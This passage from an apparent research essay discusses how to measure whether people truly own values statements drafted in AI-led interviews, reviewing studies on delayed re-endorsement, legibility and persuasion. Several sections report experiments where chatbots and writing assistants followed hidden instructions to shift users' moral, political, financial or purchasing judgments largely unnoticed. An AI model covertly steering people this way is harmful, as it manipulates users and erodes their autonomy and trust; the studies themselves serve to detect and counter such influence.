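This is useful for writing tools but complicates measurement, because a values interview is in effect a very long prompt. The participant may tell stories that they have told few other people. That effort could make the card feel like theirs even if the model misunderstood them, much as people place extra value on furniture they assembled themselves. High ownership might then reflect the participant's effort more than the card's accuracy.

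Conversely, a participant may hold a value wholeheartedly without feeling that the words are their own. Many people would say this of a prayer or a wedding vow that someone else wrote. So a study needs at least one item about the wording ("I would have put it this way") and another about the value ("I would stand by this however it was worded"). Neither item can replace Christman's test, which depends on people knowing how the card was produced.

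### Polite answers about ownership

All these scales are self-reports, so someone who says yes to a card to avoid an awkward moment can also say that it feels like theirs. The self-concordance formula corrects quite well for a habit of agreeing. If someone adds a point to all four answers, the score stays the same, because two answers count positively and two negatively. Chi and colleagues' four ownership items correct for it less well, because only one is reversed. Adding a point to every answer raises the average by half a point.

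Politeness is harder to cancel out because it depends on each item's content. A participant who wants to please will report more conviction and less pressure. Shifting each of the four self-concordance answers by one point in the flattering direction raises the score by four points, a quarter of the range. People may also answer this way to please themselves, since most of us would rather believe we act from conviction than from guilt.

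The low ownership scores for GPT-5.2's goals show that people will disown machine-written text, but participants in that study never talked with the model. It produced the goals in one step, and participants rated them on an ordinary survey page. They might have given higher ratings after a long and sympathetic conversation. Wen and Ma (2026), in *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, found that Chinese university students felt more authentic and had a stronger sense of agency after an AI system guided them in clarifying their values. Their study is the closest of these to a values interview, but feeling more authentic in general doesn't show that a particular statement is one's own, and a friendly conversation alone could produce the feeling.

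Items that make it easy to admit to politeness might help. The external reason could become "I said yes partly because it would have been awkward to say no", and the introjected one "I'd feel like a bad parent if I said this wasn't me". People might well agree with such items. Similarly, when researchers asked participants in the study by Grassi and colleagues about swaps, they often identified ones they hadn't mentioned.

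Researchers could test whether ownership items add anything to a plain agreement rating by having people answer both for their own card and for foils. The ownership items add information if people agree with both cards but claim only their own, and add nothing if people claim a foil about as readily as they agree with it. One foil should keep the details of the participant's story but draw a different value from it. For example, a participant who went through a pregnancy scare and talked about needing other people might see her story on a card about self-reliance. That card draws on her story as much as her own card does, so if she calls it hers, she is probably responding to the story and not to the value.

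## Does the endorsement last?

A participant who agrees at the end of an interview that a values card reflects their values may think differently two weeks later. Participants gave most of the ratings described so far within minutes of the conversation. Asking them again later (delayed re-endorsement) would show whether their approval lasts.

None of the studies described here showed people their model-drafted value statements again after days or weeks. The closest evidence comes from studies of value priorities, chatbot answers and moral judgments.

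### Three questions, in order

A follow-up should begin with the question that gives away the least. For a parent whose card is "Igniting Curiosity", the questions might be:

1. Free recall: *When your child refuses to do homework, what do you try to pay attention to?*
2. Choice: *Which of these four statements best expresses what you care about?* One is a reworded version of his card and the others are foils.
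3. Rating: *Here is the card from your interview. How well does it represent what you care about?*

The order of the questions matters because each one reveals part of the answer to the one before it. A parent who has just reread his card can repeat its words when asked what he attends to, and can pick it out of four statements from memory.

The recall question is about the situation and doesn't mention the card. Asking what the card said would test the father's memory of its wording, which people can forget while still living by the value it describes. If he answers that he looks for whatever gets his son talking, he has brought up the value unprompted. Many parents might say something similar, though, so the researcher needs a comparison. Readers who don't know whose card is whose could match each answer to one of several cards. The share of correct matches would show how much people retained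 of what was specific to their own cards.

Few people can list what they attend to, so a blank answer isn't a rejection of the value. The choice gives people who can't put the value into words a chance to recognise it.

Participants give the rating last, although it is the only answer researchers can compare directly with the first session. By then they have thought about the subject and read three rival statements, which alone could lower their ratings. Asking a randomly chosen group only for the rating would show how large this effect is.

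### Remembered answers and missing people

Someone who remembers giving the card a 5 may give it another 5 to be consistent, without reconsidering the card. To measure this effect, a researcher can leave out the first rating for a random half of the participants. If people who rated the card in the interview rate it higher two weeks later than people rating it for the first time, the first rating helped to produce the later one. Giving the first rating may even have changed what people think, since alterations that participants didn't notice in the choice blindness studies still influenced their attitudes a week later.

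People who disliked the interview are probably less likely to come back, which makes endorsement look more lasting than it is. Suppose that 100 people accept their card, 80 of them return and 72 accept it again. Re-endorsement is 90% among those who returned, but the figure for all 100 would be 72% if the 20 missing people had all rejected the card and 92% if they had all accepted it. Researchers should report this range. They can also check whether the people who left had given lower ratings in the first session, but the ratings will differ little if nearly everyone chose 4 or 5.

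### How much people change anyway

Some people change their answers even when nobody has tried to influence them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that researchers who collect moral preferences to guide AI systems almost always survey people only once, although moral judgments can change over time.

Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people's moral judgments stay the same over about a week. They asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should cause one person's death to save five others in each of six scenarios. Six to eight days later they asked again, with the characters renamed so that people would be less likely to remember the scenarios. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

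On average, 49% of the answers changed over an uneventful week. About a quarter of the answers ended up in a different category. In 14% of cases, someone who had favoured the sacrifice now opposed it, or the reverse, and in another 11% the answer moved onto or off the midpoint.

Reconsideration seems to explain little of this. People who had changed an answer were more likely to change it again in a third round, whereas a reasoned change of mind should usually last. Only about 17% of the changed ratings came from people who said they had changed their mind through thought or discussion.

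Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about general moral views, even though the dilemmas are designed to be hard. Endorsement of a values card might be more stable than either, because the card draws on the participant's own life, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The baseline for Schwartz's questionnaire is less complete. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people and found that it reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups. This is internal reliability, meaning that a person's answers about the same value agree with each other in a single sitting. It doesn't show how similar the answers would be a few weeks later.

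In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 100 people complete all 57 items in three sets of 19, each covering all the values. Scores from different sets correlated at 0.79 on average, although people answered the sets one after another. A researcher who uses different sets before and after a delay should therefore expect scores to differ somewhat even for people whose values haven't changed.

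### A worked example

A re-endorsement rate means little without comparisons, because people drop statements for no particular reason. Suppose participants judge statements they wrote themselves, statements a model drafted for them, and foils. Two weeks later, the researcher asks again about every statement they accepted.

| Statement | Accepted again after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Self-written | 85% |
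| Model-drafted | 80% |
| Foil | 70% |

To interpret the 80%, the researcher can work out how far the drafts get from the foils towards the self-written statements:

(80 − 70) / (85 − 70) = 10 / 15 ≈ 0.67

The drafts score two thirds on a scale where 0 means people are no more likely to keep endorsing model-drafted statements than foils, and 1 means they are as likely to keep endorsing them as their own writing. The score could exceed 1 if the model expressed people's values better than they did.

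This estimate is fragile because both differences are small. With 200 statements of each kind, all from different people, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 0.2 to 1.1. With 1,000 of each, the range would still be about 0.5 to 0.9. If people keep foils nearly as often as their own writing, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes meaningless.

The score also leaves out statements that people rejected at first. A participant who accepts one foil out of five has probably chosen the one that fits them best, so they have good reason to keep endorsing it. A study should therefore report how many statements of each kind people accepted in the first session.

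### A shift that faded within minutes

Rahman and colleagues used their three sets of items in a preregistered experiment with 200 US adults. In each of three rounds in one session, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and answered one set of items. Nobody saw an item twice, so participants couldn't repeat a remembered answer. Every dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease on a place two hours away.

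Only the second round differed between groups. Before writing their advice in that round, three groups of 50 talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to act as a thinking partner and to never advocate a value or recommend a decision. The control group of 50 read a fixed text, combined from the three models' outputs, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the third round.

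Right after the conversation, people who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests than the control group did. The shift relative to that group was 0.43 points on the six-point scale for ChatGPT (d = 0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). It came mainly from self-enhancement, Schwartz's category for values such as achievement and power. People's raw ratings of their concern for others changed little.

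By the next task, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant. Rahman and colleagues interpret the effect as temporary.

The later measurement came very soon, though. The third round took about six minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the endorsement lasts until the next day, let alone for two weeks.

The gap also narrowed partly because the control group's scores rose by 0.11 between the second and third rounds, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing. The average profiles of the three conversation groups were still about 60% as far from their starting points as they had been straight after the conversation. Perhaps giving advice on several such dilemmas gradually raises personal focus by itself, and talking with a model only speeds this up. The experiment could also have missed a small lasting effect. Rahman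 and colleagues estimate that the smallest difference they could reliably detect between two of the models' groups was about 0.37 points.

These models shifted people's priorities immediately, even though they never named a value or took a side. A values interview could do the same, since the whole conversation is about what the participant cares about. A card drafted at the end could record values that were only briefly prominent in the participant's mind, and the participant could sincerely approve it before they faded. A satisfaction score might not reveal this, since people's opinions of the models did not predict how far their priorities had shifted.

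Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, eliciting them independently, or asking again after a delay. They did not test whether any of these would improve a values interview. People who talked with a model also spent almost four minutes longer on the second round than people who read the fixed text, and this extra time may have contributed to the shift.

### Second thoughts about a chatbot's answers

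Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, used a browser extension to collect delayed ratings during ordinary chatbot use. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated answers from their usual chatbots. When participants later opened an email that closely matched an earlier conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel, the extension showed the original exchange and prompted them for new ratings.

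The extension captured 182 conversations. Participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. They lowered their trust rating 32 times and raised it eight times. Trust was the only reported dimension to change significantly (p = .045). The other four were relevance, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness.

Even the result for trust is weak. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below .05 about 23% of the time, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues mention no correction for this. The tests also seem to use very few data points. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the p-value was .068, which is what the usual version of this test gives when only four cases change, all in the same direction. The researchers therefore probably averaged each participant's ratings before running the tests. That is a sensible way to treat repeated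 answers from one person, but it leaves at most eight data points.

A larger study of this kind would still reveal little about values, because participants were judging answers, mostly about homework and assignments, and an answer can turn out to be wrong. One participant relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. That discovery was a reason to trust the answer less, but no similar discovery could show that a parent doesn't care about curiosity.

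A values study could still usefully borrow the timing of the follow-up, by asking again just after the situation on the card next comes up. After another evening of homework, a parent can say what he paid attention to. If he never thought about curiosity, that is evidence against his card. The researcher should show him the original interview only after he has answered the recall question.

Repeated questions can also change attitudes. One participant said the surveys had made her more aware of how readily the model affirmed whatever she told it. People in a values study might similarly become suspicious of their card because researchers keep asking about it, so some participants should get only one follow-up, at the end.

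### A shift that lasted two weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found much more persistent effects in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, where they used a chatbot to try to persuade people. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight scenarios were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance.

After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change their judgment. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if the rating was below 5, and in a random direction if the rating was exactly 5. In the other four rounds it made small talk, for example about cats and dogs. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated it a third time after 14 to 16 days.

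| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Made small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The people who were persuaded did not drift back toward their original judgments. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant.

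Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. Extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time, and the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. The small-talk average can't rule this out, because it mixes high ratings that would drift down with low ones that would drift up. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled it out with additional analyses.

Six people did not return. Their first ratings averaged 6.02, almost the same as the 6.06 average of those who returned. Comparing how far the chatbot had moved each group would have been more useful, since people who felt pushed might have been less willing to come back.

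The judgments were probably easy to change. In a pilot study, other people had rated these scenarios near the middle of the scale, and their average confidence was only about 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. Memory may also have helped preserve the changes. Participants in this experiment rated the same eight scenarios each time, so they could repeat the answer they had given after the conversation, while those in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues answered new items in every round. So it is hard to tell how much of the difference in duration comes from the persuasion itself.

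Still, if these results hold up, an attitude that someone set out to produce can last two weeks. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single 30-minute exercise, designed to make people value caring for others, still had an effect four weeks later. So a one-month follow-up like the one in the career trial could show that approval lasts without showing that the value is the participant's own.

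### Why people drop a card or keep it

When a participant stops endorsing a card after two weeks, the chatbot's influence may have worn off. They may also have forgotten what the card was about, or thought it over and found something wrong with it. In the last case, rejecting the card is the most considered answer they have given.

The three follow-up questions help distinguish these cases. Someone who has only forgotten the card should struggle with the recall question but recognise the value among the foils, and rate the original about as highly as before. If the chatbot's influence has passed, the participant should do little better than chance at picking out their own card and may have no particular objection to it. A participant who has thought further should be able to name their objection or the event that prompted it.

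Such explanations need checking against the answers, because in the third round of the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, some people who said they had changed their minds had not changed any ratings. A third session a month later would also help, since a participant who has found a real objection should still reject the card, while someone whose answers vary from week to week may well accept it again.

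If a participant keeps the card, the researcher can still apply Christman's test by disclosing how the interview worked. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, this would mean telling people that the chatbot had instructions to move their rating, showing them their first answer, and asking which judgment they now stand by. Some might return to their first answer, while others might keep the new one because the chatbot had made a good point.

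## Can people tell whether a changed judgment is their own?

When people rate a values card, they compare it with what they care about, and the two can differ. People who have revised a judgment have much less to compare it with. Suppose a woman thinks the death penalty should be legal, writes an essay about it with an AI assistant, and ends up thinking it should be illegal. If a researcher asks whether she endorses her new answer, she will say yes, because it is what she now thinks. She will probably also call the change an improvement, since people who oppose the death penalty tend to think that anyone who comes to oppose it is getting closer to the truth. Someone who changed his mind in the opposite direction would approve of the change for the same reason.

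Her approval may therefore only restate her new view. To learn more, the researcher needs information that doesn't depend on that view, such as what would have persuaded her beforehand, what the assistant did, and what she thinks of it. Experiments on writing with biased assistants show that people notice little of what the assistant does without help.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. For some of these participants, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for others that it is bad.

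Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Even so, those whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of the favourable assistant's users said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts in survey opinion were small: 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

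Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that their first experiment had 1,485 people write about standardised testing. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, the assistant's users ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than people who wrote alone, and the assistant had a stronger effect than the list. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words.

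The second experiment, this time with GPT-4, recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, and the control group did not move.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't show why this happens. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, or infer their opinion from it. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. If people do infer their opinion from their text, they will have trouble judging accurately whether the opinion is their own, because they would base that judgment on the same text.

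### Asking people if they were influenced

Among Jakesch and colleagues' participants, only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view and 30% of those who disagreed with it said its suggestions were unbalanced. In the newer experiments, roughly three-quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

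These answers are easy to check, because the researchers had set the bias. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences suggested in the 2023 study argued for the intended side. People's answers about whether they were influenced are much harder to check. About 34% of participants who shared the assistant's view agreed that it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", as did about 20% of those who didn't share its view. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence.

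That conclusion is plausible, but these percentages don't establish it. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by ten percentage points, which could mean that it changed only about one answer in ten. More people than that reported an influence, but some of them may have meant that the assistant gave them a new argument for an opinion they already held, which the question also covers. To find out whether the people who reported an influence were the ones whose answers changed, researchers would have to compare each person's report with how far that person moved. They could do this with the baseline answers from the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

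People may also misremember what they used to think. Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because asking earlier might have made them feel committed to their answers. Even these recalled opinions differed between assistants by 14% of a standard deviation, although the software had assigned the assistants at random. If the recalled opinions had moved towards the assistant's side, as seems likely, some participants would have seen no change to report.

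A feeling of control is no more reliable as a guide. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in charge of their writing even while they accepted opinionated suggestions. They could delete any sentence they disliked, but the assistant's suggestions still determined which ideas they considered. People's opinions of a chatbot don't help much either. Rahman and colleagues note that participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment found the chatbot about as convincing when it argued for a moral judgment as when it made small talk.

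### When warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News compares the warning to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Naaman describes telling people outright that the AI was biased. The difference matters because people could easily ignore a general disclaimer.

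More specific warnings have worked better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed a policy with a campaign's chatbot after seeing a disclosure card. They were persuaded less when the card also explained the chatbot's persuasive purpose and practices. These people wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no card (3.4 against 3.0), so they didn't resist by leaving early.

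Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, put the warnings inside the conversation. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and participants could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve. Belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the labels and by 3.3 points with them.

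This is a large reduction, but some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected in a study about manipulation. No group saw the labels beside honest advice, so we can't tell whether people rejected only the bad influence or distrusted everything the chatbot told them. Distrusting everything would protect people from manipulation without making their judgments more considered.

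Participants also rated how confident they were in their belief. Confidence rose by 11.2 points in the group without labels and 10.7 points in the group with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the Argentine election study, people were less confident in answers that the researchers had altered. Here, the people the chatbot moved much further gained just as much confidence, so a confidence rating would not have revealed the steering.

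### Choosing the direction at random

Researchers can test any question that asks people whether a view is their own by randomly assigning which side the model argues. In an invented example, an assistant argues to 100 people that the death penalty should be illegal and to another 100 that it should be legal. Afterwards, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second say it should be illegal, and 85% of each group call their final view their own.

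The rating does not detect the steering, since it is the same whichever way the assistant pushed. We can also work out how many people it missed. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from sampling error, so the gap in their answers shows how many people's views depended on which assistant they got:

70 − 40 = 30 in every 100

Of every 100 people, 30 would have given a different answer with the other assistant, but only 15 said their view was not their own. Even if all 15 were among those 30, the remaining 15 called their view their own, which is at least half of the people whose answer depended on the assistant they were assigned.

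A third group, with an assistant that takes no side, would show whether steering affects the rating at all. If 85% of that group also called their view their own, steering would not have affected the rating. If 95% did, the rating would be somewhat sensitive to steering, but not to its direction.

For this to work, the chatbot has to push people in a randomly chosen direction. Teng and colleagues' chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer, so the people it pushed in different directions had also started with different views.

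No experiment described here has run the full test on a moral judgment, but one about shopping comes close. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The software picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When the chatbot was told to promote these, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% on the search page. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade noticed any bias.

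The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. They may be right, but if the software had picked other books to promote, many people would presumably have turned down the dollar for one of those. Keeping the book therefore shows that people wanted it, but not how they came to want it.

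### Good reasons on both sides

A defender of the 85% could reply that both groups may have heard good reasons. There are serious arguments for and against the death penalty, and someone who hears a new one should sometimes change their mind. Many of our convictions depend on which books or teachers we happened to come across, and we don't disown them all for that reason. On this view, both groups are right to call their judgments their own, and the random-direction test shows only that they heard different sides of a debate.

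The reply is good, but it doesn't cover people who changed their judgment because a point was worded well or because the assistant kept returning to one side. A study can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, again choosing the favoured side at random.

| What participants read | What favours one side | What a gap between the groups would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain arguments for one side only | The reasons themselves | People responded to the reasons they were given |
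| The same arguments for both sides, at equal length | More vivid wording | The phrasing moved them |
| The same arguments for both sides, in equally plain wording | More space and repetition | The emphasis moved them |

The fixed list in the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues is a partial version of this. The list contained the model's arguments, but the assistant shifted people's views more than the list did, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the whole effect. However, people may have skimmed the list, while the assistant's suggestions kept appearing as they typed.

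In the shopping study, the chatbot's emphasis seems to have affected which books people chose. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added more caveats to the others or described them flatly. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so something else about those conversations may have led to both the tactics and the choice. Still, someone who reads only the enthusiastic description of a book can't see that the chatbot could have written one for any of the others.

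Labelling the style of each message is a less reliable way to identify reasons. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message from a persuasive model, and had another model score the messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. About half the participants barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. The belief reports can show which message to ask a participant about. The style scores are less useful because one of the examples for logic is "big studies show it", which sounds like a reason but gives the reader nothing to check.

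After the experiment, researchers could also give each group the material the other group had seen. If people changed their judgments only because they lacked half the arguments, the groups should move closer together. If the groups stay apart, the order of the arguments or a commitment to the first answer may be responsible. But phrasing doesn't always distort judgment. A vivid account of an execution can make someone appreciate a fact they had known only in the abstract, and they might reasonably count that as a reason to change their judgment.

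### Asking about the route

People partly decide for themselves whether a vivid account counts as a good reason, so it makes sense to ask them before the conversation. A researcher could list possible influences on a view about the death penalty: evidence of wrongful convictions, a constitutional argument, a story from a victim's family, the assistant's apparent confidence, or a sentence that was already half written. Participants would mark the ones they would be content to be moved by. Their answers give the researcher a standard that the new view has not affected.

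Researchers should ask for the list weeks ahead, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did with the baseline questions in their second experiment, so that people feel less bound by it. The list will be incomplete, because people can't foresee every good argument. Nearly everyone will also say they don't want mere wording to sway them. Someone may learn during the conversation that they were wrong to dismiss stories from victims' families. If what happened doesn't match the list, researchers should therefore ask further questions rather than automatically count the mismatch against the new judgment.

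After the conversation, the researcher can show participants how the model's wording entered their answer. Jakesch and colleagues' software recorded what each person typed, what the assistant suggested and what the person accepted, so a researcher could print each essay with the assistant's words in another colour. For people who accepted no suggestions but still changed their views, the printout would also have to show the suggestions they had read. It could include the assistant's hidden instruction and some arguments the assistant never offered.

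This page would be more useful if it included the person's own earlier writing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people rated a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then drafted another paragraph, which they edited until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know which paragraph was which still formed systematically different impressions from the two kinds. People can evidently edit and approve a text that gives a different impression from their own writing, and seeing both versions side by side might help them notice the difference.

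The researcher can then ask how the person reached the new view, separately from the view itself: *Leaving aside whether the death penalty should be illegal, are you content with how you came to think it should be?* The woman in the opening example can answer no without giving up her new view, much as someone can regret how they met a good friend. This question applies Christman's account of autonomy to one particular change.

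People don't often raise this question themselves. Smith and colleagues found that even with labels on the screen, participants disputed the chatbot's claims in 28.4% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Researchers should show people the text itself rather than rely on a label such as "manipulative". The labels in that study came from the chatbot's own plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs.

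Participants may also excuse an assistant's tactics because they like the conclusion they reached. To check this, the researcher can show them a second conversation in which an assistant used the same tactics to push someone toward the opposite conclusion. A participant who accepts the tactics in their own conversation but objects to them in the other is probably still judging the conclusion.

### Taking a change back

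No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people how an AI system changed one of their moral or political judgments and then let them withdraw the change. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants, after they had written, that the AI's suggestions were biased, but this did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. However, a general statement about bias tells people less about how their own judgment changed than their earlier answer shown beside the suggestions they received.

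Smith and colleagues revealed the chatbot's hidden aim at the end of their experiment and asked participants again about its advice. Among those who had seen no labels, the average intention to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not ask participants to rate the belief itself again, and people can keep what they learned from a source they no longer trust, so we don't know whether any of the 15-point shift went away.

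The bookshop study gives the clearest case of withdrawal. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books the system had promoted, then offered them the choice between the book and the dollar again. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points from roughly a third, a net loss of about one in seven of those who had kept it at first. In the search group, which had seen sponsored books at the top of the page, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which could have been chance.

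Giving up a book for a dollar is much easier than admitting that one was talked into a moral view, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many people would withdraw a judgment. It is also unclear what people were reacting to. The fall was just as large among participants who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout and so already knew which books the chatbot was promoting. They may have learned something from the fuller explanation, or resented taking part in an experiment on manipulation.

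In one essay on the death penalty from Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study, the assistant suggested that the punishment violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A writer who learns that the assistant was instructed to argue this side still has to decide whether the argument is good, and resentment would be a poor reason to return to her old judgment. If she had marked constitutional arguments as acceptable weeks earlier, and can still defend this one after reading the best reply to it, she has good grounds for keeping her new view.

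## Can another person use the statement to predict its author?

Most of the measures so far depend on the author's opinion of a statement, but an author can approve of a statement too vague to guide anyone. Researchers can check for this with a test of third-party legibility, in which a reader who sees only the statement predicts how its author will judge new cases. The author judges the same cases separately, and the researcher counts how often the predictions match the author's judgments.

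Readers can find a statement clear and still predict its author badly. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have had a similar problem, so *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured clarity and prediction separately. Participants predicted a system's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and also rated whether each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could alter examples and watch the model's predictions and explanations change, but they still predicted its outputs on new examples only slightly better than by guessing.

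A reader doesn't have to agree with the statement to predict its author. An atheist can predict fairly well what the person who wrote the "Religious Adherence" card would advise a Christian to do. Predictions from readers who share the value may even be weaker evidence, because those readers can be right by reporting their own view. Matching a card to the right interview transcript is a different task from predicting the author's views, because a reader could do it from a single detail, such as a pregnancy scare, without knowing what the author would think about anything else.

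### Three cards about honesty

Suppose a man is about to put his savings into a business, and a friend thinks the plan will fail. Should the friend say so before asking any questions about the plan?

A reader who knows only that the author believes in being "honest and caring" can't predict the author's answer. Honesty is a reason to speak up, but caring could mean either protecting the man's savings or sparing his feelings.

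The three sample honesty cards from Klingefjord and colleagues give a reader more information for predicting what their author would do. "Epistemic Humility" is about doubts and evidence, "Honest Exchange" is about precise wording and inviting the other person's view, and "Embodied Authenticity" is about speaking from the heart even when it feels risky. The table shows what a reader might predict from each card, depending on how much the friend knows.

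| Statement | The friend knows little about the trade | The friend has audited such businesses for years |
|---|---|---|
| "Be honest and caring" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Epistemic Humility | No | Yes |
| Honest Exchange | No | No |
| Embodied Authenticity | Yes | Yes |

Telling the three cards apart requires both versions of the case, so a legibility test needs several cases, including some on which people with similar values would disagree.

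Klingefjord and colleagues want values to be clear enough that people can judge a model's behaviour by them. As support, they give a sample conversation in which GPT-4 retrieves suitable cards and uses them to answer a worried parent. The example makes it plausible that cards give more guidance than slogans, but the researchers didn't test whether readers can predict an author's judgments from a card.

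### What is specific to the author

Such a test needs controls, because readers can often guess what most people would say. In an invented example, readers predict yes-or-no judgments under three conditions:

| What the reader sees | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The author's card | 75% |
| Another participant's card | 65% |
| No card | 60% |

Without a card, readers predict better than chance because they know roughly how people judge such cases. Another participant's card adds five points, perhaps because it draws attention to relevant considerations or because the two participants have something in common. The author's own card adds ten more, and only those ten are specific to the author. A study that didn't also test another participant's card would attribute all 15 points to the author's card.

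With 400 predictions in each condition, the ten-point difference has a range of roughly 4 to 16 points from sampling error alone. The true range would be wider, because predictions about the same author or by the same reader are not independent. Each reader should see only one version for a given author, because readers who see a second will remember their earlier answers.

No reader could predict 100% of the answers, because people's own answers vary. Suppose authors give the same answer a week later in 80% of cases, and that the differences are random slips from a settled view. A reader who knew every author's settled view would then match about 89% of their answers, so a score of 75% is closer to the maximum than it looks.

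### Scoring an interview by prediction

Researchers scored interviews this way before values cards existed. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model asks people what they want and uses their answers to predict their decisions. They gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences about online articles, the format of email addresses, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

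Some participants wrote a description unaided. Others answered questions from GPT-4, which asked them to judge invented cases, answer yes or no, or reply at greater length. In the study of articles, two more groups labelled existing examples. The instructions came close to defining legibility, since they told participants to answer so that a reader could "make judgments as close to your own as possible."

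Participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used what each person had written to estimate how likely they were to say yes to each case. If GPT-4 estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues compared these scores with GPT-4's scores when it knew nothing about the person.

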